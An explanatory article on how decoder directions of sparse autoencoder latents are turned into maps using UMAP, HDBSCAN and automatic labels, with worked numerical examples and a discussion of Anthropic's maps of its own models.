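# Neighbourhood Maps of Sparse Autoencoder Latents in Decoder Space

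## What are the points on a map of an autoencoder's latents?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. Each part is called a latent (Anthropic's papers use the word "feature"). One autoencoder may have thousands or millions of latents, and the full set is called its dictionary. Every latent has a direction in the space of the larger model's activations. A map of latents shows each direction as a point and puts similar directions near each other.

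### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to these numbers. The running total through the layers is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the token's activation there. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives the length of the list for many models, including 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 12,288 in GPT-3. The numbers can be read as coordinates, so each activation is an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

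Reading the coordinates of the residual stream one at a time reveals little, because nothing in the architecture singles out its axes. Even in layers where individual neurons do have a special status, they tend to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

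The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction instead of an axis and letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in a small network trained to compress five input properties into two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, pointing at the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, because one active property makes its neighbours look slightly active too. When properties are rarely active, they are rarely active together, so the benefit of representing more of them outweighs the interference.

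Whether large language models work this way is still an open question. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call superposition a hypothesis and point out that neurons with mixed responses can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They add that methods like the sparse autoencoder can find interpretable directions even without superposition, so a dictionary of interpretable latents does not prove the hypothesis.

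### Cosine similarity, and why so many directions fit

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which equals the cosine of the angle between them.

The vectors a = (2, 1, 2) and b = (1, 2, 2) have dot product 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Both have length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so their cosine similarity is 8/(3×3), or about 0.89, and the angle between them is about 27°. The vector c = (2, −2, −1) also has length 3. Its dot product with a is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, so a and c are perpendicular. Its dot product with b is 2 − 4 − 2 = −4, which gives a similarity of about −0.44 and an angle wider than a right angle. Some software uses cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity. That distance is about 0.11 for a and b, 1 for a and c, and about 1.44 for b and c.

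A space of n dimensions can hold at most n directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. This is because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. The dot product of two random vectors of length one is a sum of n terms, each around 1/n in size and as likely to be negative as positive. Most of the sum cancels, leaving around √n × 1/n, or 1/√n. That is 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.036 in 768 and 0.009 in 12,288. A dot product of 0.1 already means an angle of 84°. Luisto also gives a geometric version, in which one direction is the north pole and nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator.

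For any fixed tolerance, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved a version that applies more closely to models. Suppose there are m properties, at most k are active at once, and a single dot product must recover each property's value to within a fixed error. Then on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, so for a fixed k the number of properties can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

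"Exponentially" can mislead at the sizes of real models, though. Luisto applies a standard theorem, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, to 768 dimensions and gets a guarantee of only 13 directions with similarities within a third of zero, even though 768 exactly perpendicular directions exist. For similarities within 0.1 of zero, he puts the achievable number between roughly a thousand and a hundred thousand. So thousands of directions do fit, but the theorems give little help in narrowing down the number.

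The directions for related concepts don't have to be perpendicular. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) revives an older idea about distributed representations, that overlap between related concepts can carry meaning, and offers evidence for it from a small set of concepts with human ratings. Maps depend on something like this being true, because if every pair of directions were equally close to perpendicular, no latent would be closer to some latents than to others.

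### The autoencoder and its decoder directions

Nobody tells a sparse autoencoder which concepts to look for. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes one number for each latent i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a vector of learned weights, cᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The latent is active, or "fires", when the result is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the m latents:

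x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Each dᵢ is a vector with as many coordinates as x, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity small, on average over a great deal of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + … + fₘ(x)‖dₘ‖)

The squared term penalises bad reconstruction. The term with λ penalises activity, so that only a few latents fire on any one token. In the dictionaries that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the average was under 300 out of a million or more. (Some later designs drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest activations. The decoder works the same way.)

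The vector dᵢ is a column of the decoder's weight matrix. It can be treated as latent i's direction because, in the reconstruction equation, the latent adds nothing but a multiple of dᵢ to the rebuilt activation when it fires. Only the size of that multiple changes from token to token.

The column's length has no meaning on its own, because doubling dᵢ and halving fᵢ leaves x̂ unchanged. If the penalty counted only the fᵢ, training could lower it by shrinking every activation and lengthening every column, with no gain in sparsity. Many researchers prevent this by fixing the columns at length one. Templeton and colleagues instead included the length in the penalty, as in the formula above, and divided it out afterwards. Both methods produce a vector of length one, the latent's decoder direction, and a decoder map plots these directions. For vectors of length one, cosine similarity equals the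 dot product.

One could map the encoder vectors eᵢ instead, since they have the same number of coordinates. But an encoder vector's direction depends partly on which other properties it must not respond to, whereas a decoder direction is what the latent contributes. Garg and colleagues use the example of two properties, "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. Suppose cat is (1, 0) and happy is (0.6, 0.8). A vector that detects cat without responding to happy has to be perpendicular to happy. The vector (1, −0.75) works because its dot product is 1 with cat and 0 with happy, but it points 37° away from cat.

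The points on a map depend on the autoencoder's training run as well as on the model, so a decoder direction is not necessarily a unit that the model itself uses. Training the same autoencoder again from a different random start can give a substantially different dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half the latents stay the same, although broader groups of related latents may be more stable.

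### Dead latents, splitting and labels

A dead latent is one that does not fire on a large sample of text. Templeton and colleagues counted about 65% of the latents in their largest dictionary as dead, using a sample of ten million tokens. The rate depends heavily on the model. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical autoencoders on different models and found almost no dead latents for GPT-2 but 72% for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They traced the dead latents to activations whose average is large compared with their variation, and subtracting the average beforehand eliminated most of them. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test on synthetic data, some latents counted as dead did fire, but too rarely for the sample to catch. A dead latent still has a decoder column, so it appears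 on the map unless the mapmaker removes it.

Feature splitting occurs when several more specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues coined the term after training dictionaries of several sizes on the same model. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The dictionary with 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode to readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 had many more. High similarity between two decoder columns is a hint that splitting has happened, but *DECODE* (2026) cautions that the boundary between two split latents sometimes matches no difference in concept.

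A label is a short description of what a latent responds to. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the common labelling method, which is to collect the texts on which the latent fires and ask a language model what they have in common. Labels can be wrong, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports incorrect ones even among the latents that did best at particular classification tasks. A decoder map places the points without using their labels, so it is an empirical finding when neighbours have related labels.

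### Lists, graphs and layouts

People use the word "map" for three objects. The simplest is a list of latents ranked by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions and that of one chosen latent. The latents at the top of the list form the chosen latent's neighbourhood. The list gives exact similarities, but only for one latent at a time.

Repeating this for every latent and linking each one to its k nearest neighbours produces a neighbour graph. The links can carry the measured similarities, so the graph is exact for the pairs it includes, but it omits every pair beyond the cut-off. Even an isolated latent gets k neighbours, however weak the resemblance, so a link without its similarity value is weak evidence that two latents are alike.

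A layout assigns each latent a position on a flat page. The usual tool is UMAP, an algorithm that builds a weighted neighbour graph and then computes positions that approximately fit it. At most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance from one another, but a dictionary may contain thousands of directions that are nearly perpendicular and so nearly the same distance apart. Any flat picture of them has to put some pairs too near and others too far. Distances in a layout are therefore only estimates of how similar two latents are, and the neighbour list is more reliable.

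### What a decoder map leaves out

The positions on a decoder map come from the decoder's weights alone, so the map cannot show when a latent fires, how often it fires, or which others fire with it. Two latents co-activate when both are above zero on the same token, and counting these tokens requires running text through the model. Bricken and colleagues made a UMAP layout from decoder directions, but when they drew a graph of how their mathematics and physics latents split, they linked latents whose activations were similar.

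The two kinds of evidence often agree. Duplicate latents, for example, have similar directions and tend to fire together. The evidence conflicts in what researchers call absorption. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S, which does not fire on the word "short" because a more specific "short" latent fires instead. The specific latent's direction has taken on part of the general one's, so the two directions overlap even though the latents do not fire together on that word. Conversely, a latent for French and a latent for cooking might both fire throughout a French recipe while their directions are nearly perpendicular.

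People put up with these gaps because the alternative is to read through the whole dictionary. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 12 million latents that are not dead. Reading them at one minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about a century of full-time work. Automatic labels make each latent quicker to review, but there are still 12 million labels to read. Hussein and colleagues used a map for a dictionary of only 16,384 latents, arguing that even thousands are hard to sift through. With a map, someone who has found one interesting latent can at least look at its neighbours.

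## How is a decoder matrix turned into a map?

The usual steps for turning a decoder's weight matrix into a map are to remove dead latents, scale the columns to length one, find each latent's nearest neighbours, weight the links between neighbours, compute a layout, group the latents into clusters and attach labels. Standard software does most of this in a few lines of code, so it is easy to overlook how much information some steps discard.

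### Preparing the columns

The column of a dead latent holds whatever values training left there, so its position on a map means nothing. Dead latents are easy to remove, but latents that fire very rarely are harder to deal with. Bricken and colleagues measured each latent's density, the fraction of tokens on which it fires. In one dictionary, the latents fell into two groups, with densities around 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the denser group were interpretable, compared with almost none in the rarer group. The researchers suspected that the rarer group was a by-product of training rather than a property of the model. Density alone could not always separate the groups, so they also looked at each latent's offset and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors.

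Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose replication Bricken and colleagues published alongside their paper, found no dead latents in his autoencoder, but more than half of its latents fired on fewer than 1 token in 10,000. These rare latents had almost the same encoder vector but different decoder vectors, so a decoder map would not necessarily show them as one clump that a mapmaker could remove.

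Some mapmakers also remove latents because of their content. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), by the interpretability company Goodfire, presents an interactive map of a dictionary the company trained on a large open model from Meta. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the latents, counting both dead latents and ones it judged harmful, and about 30% from a dictionary for a smaller Llama model. The harmful latents mostly concerned graphic descriptions of crimes. The map therefore lacks some of the harmful concepts a reader might search for.

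If training did not already fix the columns at length one, the next step is to normalise them, because the standard UMAP program, umap-learn, uses straight-line distance by default. Without normalisation, the columns (1, 0) and (5, 0) are 4 units apart even though they point in the same direction. Once all columns have length one, the squared straight-line distance between two of them is 2 − 2(dᵢ · dⱼ), which is twice their cosine distance, so both measures rank a latent's neighbours in the same order.

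In Goodfire's map, latents that respond to special formatting tokens appear as isolated points and small clusters. One of Goodfire's two explanations is that these tokens have very large activations, so their latents may have a large magnitude and lie far from everything else. This explanation requires the map's distances to depend on the vectors' lengths, which they don't if the decoder columns are normalised.

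### Finding the nearest neighbours

An exact search for neighbours computes the dot product of every pair of columns and keeps the k largest for each latent. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can handle. The 12 million live latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet form 72 trillion pairs, and each dot product takes thousands of multiplications.

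*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) avoids most of this work with an approximate method, nearest-neighbour descent, which relies on a neighbour of a neighbour often being a neighbour too. Each latent starts with a rough list of candidates. The algorithm compares the latent with the neighbours of the latents on its list, replaces an entry whenever it finds a closer latent, and repeats until the lists hardly change.

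The rough lists can come from random-projection trees. Each tree splits the dictionary in two with a random plane, then keeps splitting each part the same way until the groups are small. Latents in the same small group become one another's first candidates. McInnes, in *Source code for umap.umap_*, sets the number of trees and rounds with formulas based on the size of the data, which give 11 trees and at most 14 rounds for 16,384 latents.

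Nobody has proved a limit on how long nearest-neighbour descent takes, but in its inventors' experiments the computation required grew roughly as N^1.14 for N points. For exact search, it grows as N². Going from 16,384 latents to 12 million therefore multiplies the computation by more than 500,000 for exact search, but by only about 1,800 for nearest-neighbour descent if the trend holds.

This shortcut misses some neighbours. McInnes and colleagues consider this acceptable because reducing the data to a few dimensions introduces errors anyway. That is reasonable for a picture, but not for a reliable list of the latents closest to a particular one. An exact list for a single latent requires only one dot product with each other latent, or 12 million in total, compared with 72 trillion for all pairs.

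### Weighting the links

The links of a neighbour graph could simply carry the cosine similarities. UMAP instead gives each link a weight that depends on how the distance compares with the latent's other distances. For latent i and one of its k nearest neighbours j, at distance d(i, j), the weight is

w(i → j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the distance from latent i to its nearest neighbour, so the link to that neighbour always has weight 1. The number σᵢ controls how quickly the weights fall for neighbours further away. UMAP searches for the σᵢ that makes the k weights add up to log₂(k), a target that McInnes and colleagues chose by experiment.

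Take k = 4 and a latent P whose neighbours are at cosine distances 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.60. Then ρ is 0.30, and subtracting it leaves 0, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.30. Since log₂(4) is 2, σ has to satisfy

1 + exp(−0.10/σ) + exp(−0.25/σ) + exp(−0.30/σ) = 2

The solution is σ ≈ 0.178. Another latent, Q, has neighbours at distances 0.80, 0.82, 0.85 and 0.86. Subtracting 0.80 leaves 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06, each a fifth of the corresponding number for P. So σ is also a fifth as large, about 0.036, and the weights are the same as P's.

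| Neighbour | Distance from P | Distance from Q | Weight for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.570 |
| Third | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.245 |
| Fourth | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.185 |

P has a neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.70, whereas Q's nearest neighbour has a similarity of only 0.20. That is not much above the 0.14 or so that would typically separate chance from Q's closest match among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions. UMAP's weights do not reflect Q's lack of close neighbours, and the standard layout step cannot recover this information because it uses only those weights. Replacing cosine distances with straight-line distances between the normalised columns gives much the same result, with P's and Q's weights differing by at most about 0.02.

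McInnes and colleagues derive this rescaling from the assumption that the points are spread evenly over a curved surface, so any crowding comes from measuring distance in the wrong way. Giving each point its own scale evens out the crowding. They concede that real data rarely meet this assumption. Decoder directions probably don't, since Bricken and colleagues concluded from their dictionaries that related latents form denser groups. If so, the rescaling evens out real differences in density that a mapmaker would want to see.

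umap-learn's manual, the *UMAP API Guide*, warns that the algorithm gives a point maximally different from all the others perfect similarity to an essentially random set of points. Too many of these links can connect parts of the data that should be separate. Q is a milder case of the same problem. The disconnection_distance setting cuts all links at or above a chosen distance, and a value of 0.70 would remove all of Q's links and none of P's. For distance measures with an upper limit, the default is that limit. For cosine distance it is 2, the distance between opposite directions, so the default would keep Q's links. An option called densMAP, off by default, adds a term to the layout objective that favours keeping crowded regions crowded.

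So far each link has a direction, and the weight from i to j can differ from the weight from j to i. UMAP combines the two weights, here a and b, into one:

w = a + b − ab

The combined weight, a + b − ab, equals the probability that at least one of two independent events happens when their probabilities are a and b. Suppose P's link to a latent R has weight 0.570 and R's link back to P has weight 0.185. The combined weight is 0.570 + 0.185 − 0.105 = 0.65. If P is not among R's nearest neighbours, b is zero and the combined weight is 0.570. The graph therefore keeps links that run in only one direction, and a latent can end up with more than k links. For Q and its nearest neighbour, a is 1, so the combined weight is 1 whatever b is. The graph links Q with weight 1 to a latent with a similarity of 0.20, even if that latent has dozens of closer neighbours.

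### Laying out the graph

To turn the graph into a picture, UMAP also needs a measure of similarity between positions on the page. For two latents drawn a distance r apart, it uses

v = 1 / (1 + a·r^(2b))

The constants a and b (not the link weights above) come from fitting this smooth curve to a simpler target. The target is 1 when r is at most a chosen value, min_dist, and exp(−(r − min_dist)) beyond it. If min_dist is 0.1, for example, the target falls to 0.41 at r = 1 and 0.15 at r = 2.

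A good layout is one where the page similarities v match the link weights w. UMAP measures the mismatch with a cross-entropy, summed over all pairs of latents:

C = Σ [ w·log(w/v) + (1 − w)·log((1 − w)/(1 − v)) ]

Only v changes as the points move, so minimising C is the same as minimising

−Σ [ w·log v + (1 − w)·log(1 − v) ]

The log v term is large when strongly linked latents lie far apart, and the log(1 − v) term is large when unlinked latents lie close together. Reducing the sum therefore pulls linked latents together and pushes unlinked ones apart. A fully linked pair with v = 0.05 adds about 3.0 to the sum, as does an unlinked pair with v = 0.95. A single pair is best placed where v equals w, but this cannot hold for every pair at once on a flat page.

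UMAP usually starts from a spectral layout, which takes the initial coordinates from eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. It then improves the positions in many passes, or epochs. Evaluating the whole sum would mean going through every pair in every epoch, so McInnes and colleagues use random samples instead:

1. Go through the links and use each one with a probability equal to its weight. Over 200 epochs, a link of weight 1 comes up every time and a link of weight 0.185 about 37 times.
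2. When a link comes up, move one of its latents a little towards the other.
3. Pick a few latents at random and move the same latent a little away from each of them.
4. Shrink the size of the moves from epoch to epoch until it reaches zero.

The sampling treats every randomly picked latent as unlinked. This is occasionally wrong, but a random latent in a large dictionary is very unlikely to be a real neighbour. The work in each epoch grows with the number of links, which is roughly k times the number of latents, rather than with the number of pairs. By default, umap-learn picks five random latents for each link it uses and runs 200 epochs for large datasets and 500 for small ones. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same dictionary can give different layouts.

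The two settings that people change most are n_neighbors and min_dist. The first is k, the number of neighbours in the graph, which determines how much of each latent's surroundings UMAP takes into account. Its default is 15, and the manual recommends values from 2 to 100. The code counts the latent itself, so 15 means 14 other latents, with weights that add up to log₂(15), or about 3.9. (P and Q would still get identical weights under this convention.) The second setting, min_dist, controls how tightly the layout may pack latents together and has a default of 0.1. It does not affect the graph, and McInnes and colleagues call it "an essentially aesthetic parameter".

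Bricken and colleagues used cosine distance and 15 neighbours for both of their two-dimensional maps. They set min_dist to 0.05 for a map that combined their dictionaries of 512 and 4,096 latents, and to 0.01 for a map that also included their dictionary of 16,384 latents. Several dictionaries can share one map because their decoder columns all lie in the same activation space.

### Force-directed layouts

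UMAP's layout step is a type of force-directed layout, which treats a graph as a physical system where links pull their ends together and all the points push one another away. The program moves the points step by step according to these forces, and gradually weakens the forces so that the points settle. A mapmaker can also apply this kind of layout directly to a neighbour graph whose links are weighted by cosine similarity instead of UMAP's weights.

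Using the similarities themselves as link strengths preserves the difference between P and Q. Suppose a link of similarity s pulls its ends together with a force of s × r when they are a distance r apart, and any two points push each other away with a force of c/r, where c is a constant. Two latents on their own come to rest where the forces balance, at r = √(c/s). The similarity to the nearest neighbour is 0.70 for P and 0.20 for Q, so Q rests about 1.9 times as far from its neighbour as P does. Under UMAP's weights, both pairs have a link of strength 1. The mapmaker can also drop all links below some similarity, such as 0.3, which would leave Q with no links.

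With more than two latents, many other points attract or repel each one, so distances on the page still only approximate the similarities. Computing the repulsion between all pairs at every step takes too long for large dictionaries, so they need a shortcut like UMAP's random sampling.

### Clusters and noise

People pick out groups on a finished layout by eye. To define groups by a fixed rule, several mapmakers use HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for regions where points are dense. Unlike many clustering methods, it can leave points ungrouped. In *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, McInnes and Healy (2017) use the term "partitioning" for methods that force every point into a group. K-means does this, and it also requires the user to choose the number of groups in advance. Partitioning a dictionary would put even latents with no close relatives into groups.

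The manual for the hdbscan software library breaks the algorithm into five steps. The first replaces the distances. A latent's core distance is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, so it is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. The new distance between latents i and j, their mutual reachability distance, is the largest of three numbers:

max{core(i), core(j), d(i, j)}

With k = 3, P has a core distance of 0.55 and Q has one of 0.85. P and its nearest neighbour are now at least 0.55 apart instead of 0.30, and Q is at least 0.85 from everything. Pushing isolated points away keeps a stray latent between two groups from joining them.

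The second and third steps build a hierarchy. If every pair of latents is linked, removing the links from longest to shortest splits the dictionary into smaller and smaller connected groups. HDBSCAN gets the same result from far fewer links by using a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the latents with the smallest total length.

The fourth step simplifies the hierarchy by applying a minimum cluster size. When a cluster splits and one side is smaller than the minimum, HDBSCAN removes that side's latents from the cluster and treats the larger side as the same cluster. A split produces two new clusters only if both sides reach the minimum.

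In the last step, HDBSCAN chooses the clusters that persist over a wide range of distances. It works with λ = 1/distance, which grows as the threshold shrinks, and gives each cluster a stability score:

stability = Σ (λₚ − λ_birth)

The sum runs over the latents p in the cluster, where λ_birth is the value at which the cluster appears and λₚ is the value at which latent p leaves it.

Suppose five weekday latents and five month latents separate from the rest of a dictionary at distance 0.80, where λ is 1.25. They form one calendar cluster until distance 0.50, where λ is 2, and then split into weekdays and months. The calendar cluster has a stability of 10 × (2 − 1.25) = 7.5. If each smaller cluster breaks up at distance 0.40, where λ is 2.5, its stability is 5 × (2.5 − 2) = 2.5. Their total of 5 is less than 7.5, so HDBSCAN keeps the calendar cluster. If the smaller clusters instead last until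 distance 0.25, where λ is 4, each has a stability of 10. Their total of 20 exceeds 7.5, so HDBSCAN reports weekdays and months as separate clusters.

A simpler method is to cut the whole hierarchy at one distance, ε. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) explains that this gives the same clusters as a slightly modified version of DBSCAN, the older algorithm that HDBSCAN extends. But a single cut applies the same density threshold to the entire dictionary. In the second version of the calendar example, a cut at 0.60 gives one cluster and a cut at 0.40 gives two, and the best cut for another group of latents may be different.

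HDBSCAN gives every latent outside the chosen clusters the label −1, which stands for noise. The word can mislead, because a latent may respond to one clear concept and still count as noise if no other latents have similar directions. In some dictionaries for GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2, most latents are labelled noise.

Mapmakers also differ in whether they reduce the dimensions before clustering. Bricken and colleagues reduced their decoder columns to ten dimensions with UMAP and then ran HDBSCAN on the result. *HDBSCAN is surprisingly effective at finding interpretable clusters*, a post signed Team Steer, ran the algorithm on the decoder matrix itself with cosine similarity. Both used a minimum cluster size of 3.

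Reducing the dimensions first can make HDBSCAN faster. *FISHDBC* (2019) notes that computing all the reachability distances takes on the order of n² steps for n points, and that the faster version of HDBSCAN works only with certain distance functions. Some of the search structures used to speed it up also work best in few dimensions. The drawback is that HDBSCAN then receives distances that UMAP has already rescaled. In the original cosine distances, Q is at least 0.85 from every other point, so HDBSCAN is likely to label it as noise. If UMAP is run first, it ties Q to its nearest neighbour at full strength, and Q may end up inside a cluster.

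### Attaching labels

The labels come last, and their quality depends partly on which texts the labelling model is given. For each latent, Bricken and colleagues gave 49 examples to Anthropic's Claude 2: ten from the latent's strongest activations, 24 from weaker levels, five from random text, and ten showing its top tokens in different contexts. They also included the next tokens that the latent made more or less likely. To measure the label's accuracy, they had Claude 2 predict, in a separate conversation and from the label alone, how strongly the latent would fire on 60 new examples.

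Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, used a simpler procedure to label 36,864 latents from the small open model SmolLM2. For each latent, they collected the 16 contexts with the strongest activations and asked OpenAI's GPT5-mini for a short description. A label based only on the strongest activations can miss what a latent does when it fires weakly.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler also converted each latent's label into a vector with a text-embedding model and arranged the latents by the similarity of those vectors. Neighbours on such a map have similar labels by construction, so their closeness is not evidence about the decoder directions. A wrong label also puts a latent in the wrong place.

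A latent's position on a decoder map does not depend on its label, so someone who notices a wrong label can correct it without recomputing anything. *Interactive SAE Feature Explorer*, a program for browsing dictionaries of the image model DINOv3, lets users enter their own labels for latents. It shows a user's label instead of the automatic one when both exist, and tags automatic labels with "[auto]".

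## What do Anthropic's maps of its own models show?

Anthropic published its first map of a dictionary in October 2023, for a one-layer language model. In May 2024 it published maps for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. In both cases, latents with related labels were near one another. The 2024 paper gives less detail than the 2023 paper about how the researchers made the maps, but makes a stronger claim about what closeness means.

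### The map of a one-layer model

The 2023 model has a single block of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the activity of those neurons, not on the residual stream, so the decoder space of this map has 512 dimensions, one per neuron. The main map plots 4,096 latents from one dictionary together with 512 from a smaller one, which lets readers see which latents of the larger dictionary surround a given latent of the smaller one.

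HDBSCAN found this map's clusters in the separate ten-dimensional reduction, which had a looser packing setting than the picture (a min_dist of 0.1 instead of 0.05). Two latents in the same cluster can therefore sit some distance apart in the picture. But the picture and the clusters both start from each latent's 15 nearest neighbours by cosine distance, so agreement between them is to be expected. Another run of UMAP arranged the clusters and the leftover latents along a line, which set the order of the accompanying list.

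A second map adds the dictionary of 16,384 latents, for 20,992 points in all. The latents for base64 form a tight group, as do those for Arabic script and many other specific contexts. Bricken and colleagues took this as confirmation that similar latents have small angles between their decoder directions. The map alone can't establish that, because UMAP gives full weight to a latent's nearest neighbour however wide the angle between them, but it does suggest that the base64 latents are closer to one another than to most of the dictionary. An appendix to the paper gives more direct evidence, though it doesn't report the angles. The three base64 latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary have similar decoder vectors, while their encoder vectors are further apart, which helps the autoencoder distinguish them.

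Those three latents also illustrate why it helps to read neighbours together. The latents for letters and for digits predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to another digit. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to tokenization, since two digits in a row would usually have formed a single token. The third latent, for encoded readable text, followed no obvious rule at first. The first clue was that it responded strongly to the token ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces, and its strongest examples then confirmed the pattern. Someone who saw only the third latent could easily have mistaken it for a defective copy of the general base64 latent.

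In the researchers' graph of mathematics and physics latents, which links two latents when the similarity of their activations exceeds about 0.4, latents merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next. This doesn't support reading the joint map as a family tree, with each latent of the small dictionary surrounded by its own descendants. Some splitting may also not show up as closeness. A small dictionary has a latent that fires on the token "P" at the start of a word, and larger dictionaries have many latents for that token in different contexts, which the researchers found by hand rather than by cosine similarity.

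### Why related latents might clump

Before this work, Anthropic's researchers mostly pictured directions as repelling one another and spreading out evenly, because overlap causes interference. After seeing the clumps, Bricken and colleagues concluded that this picture was incomplete.

The researchers thought related latents might have similar directions because they fire together or because they should have similar effects on what the model does next. They suspected that the second reason matters more. For example, many latents fire on full stops in slightly different kinds of text. Nearly all of them should make the model predict a space and a capital letter, so it makes sense for them to push the neurons in nearly the same direction.

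On this view, there is an ideal, very large set of latents, and the model packs similar ones tightly together. A small dictionary represents the same concepts with fewer and vaguer latents, so it can summarize a larger one. This is a conjecture, and the paper mentions an alternative. Some properties may vary continuously and so occupy a curved surface instead of a single direction. A dictionary would then cut the surface into pieces, with larger dictionaries producing smaller pieces, and there might be no correct number of latents to find. On a map, the pieces of one surface could look much like a group of separate but similar concepts.

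The idea that latents with similar directions have similar effects is easiest to check in a one-layer model, where the neurons' output goes almost directly into the prediction of the next token. In the middle of a large model, many more layers follow, so two latents could have similar directions without any similarity in effect that a person could see in the predicted words.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

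Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The table gives each dictionary's size, the share of its latents that were dead, and the number alive. The last column gives the number of San Francisco latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, an example discussed below.

| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Live | San Francisco latents |
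|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| Middle | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| Largest | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 11 |

Even a map of all the live latents would be incomplete. The researchers report only that each dictionary accounts for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and anything the model represents in the remaining variance has no point on the map.

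The paper came with an interactive UMAP. Its text describes three neighbourhoods in detail, each centred on one latent. The neighbourhoods include latents from all three dictionaries, and cosine similarity measures how close the latents are.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

The first neighbourhood surrounds a Golden Gate Bridge latent from the largest dictionary. Latents for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, are close to it. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, all at least partly in California, are further out. Latents for tourist destinations abroad, including the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are further still. In its public summary of the research, Anthropic also lists nearby latents for Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the Californian governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906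 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in the city.

Templeton and colleagues concluded that distance in decoder space "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space". This is a fair description of the example, but "relatedness" covers at least two things here. Gavin Newsom is related to the bridge through California, and the Isle of Skye is related to it as another place that tourists visit. Cosine similarity is a single number and can't distinguish these kinds of relatedness, so someone looking for other bridges in this neighbourhood would have to pick them out from latents about basketball and politics.

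The bridge latent also fires weakly on text about other San Francisco landmarks. This may not be separate evidence that the neighbours are related, because the overlap between their decoder directions could cause it. If the Alcatraz latent adds 10 units along its own direction, and that direction has a similarity of 0.3 with the bridge's, the activation also moves 3 units along the bridge's direction. Templeton and colleagues list this kind of interference as one possible reason for the weak firing. They also suggest that the model may use weak activations to represent uncertainty, or that the latent may respond most strongly to central examples and less to related ones.

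### Immunology

The second neighbourhood, around an immunology latent from the smallest dictionary, has clearer groups. Latents for people with weakened immune systems and the causes of that condition are at the top of the picture. The latents down and to the left cover first particular illnesses such as colds and flu, then immune responses, then organs involved in immunity. Those down and to the right cover microscopic parts of the immune system, such as immunoglobulins, and then techniques such as vaccination.

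A group for immunity in legal and social contexts is at the bottom, well apart from the others. It's the most interesting part of the picture, because medicine and law have little in common. It may be there because the model represents an abstract idea of protection that applies to both. A more mundane possibility is that English uses the same word for both, and latents that respond to a word can have similar directions whatever the word means in context. The neighbourhood is consistent with both explanations. Testing the latents on texts that describe legal immunity without the word, or in a language with separate words for the two senses, would help distinguish them.

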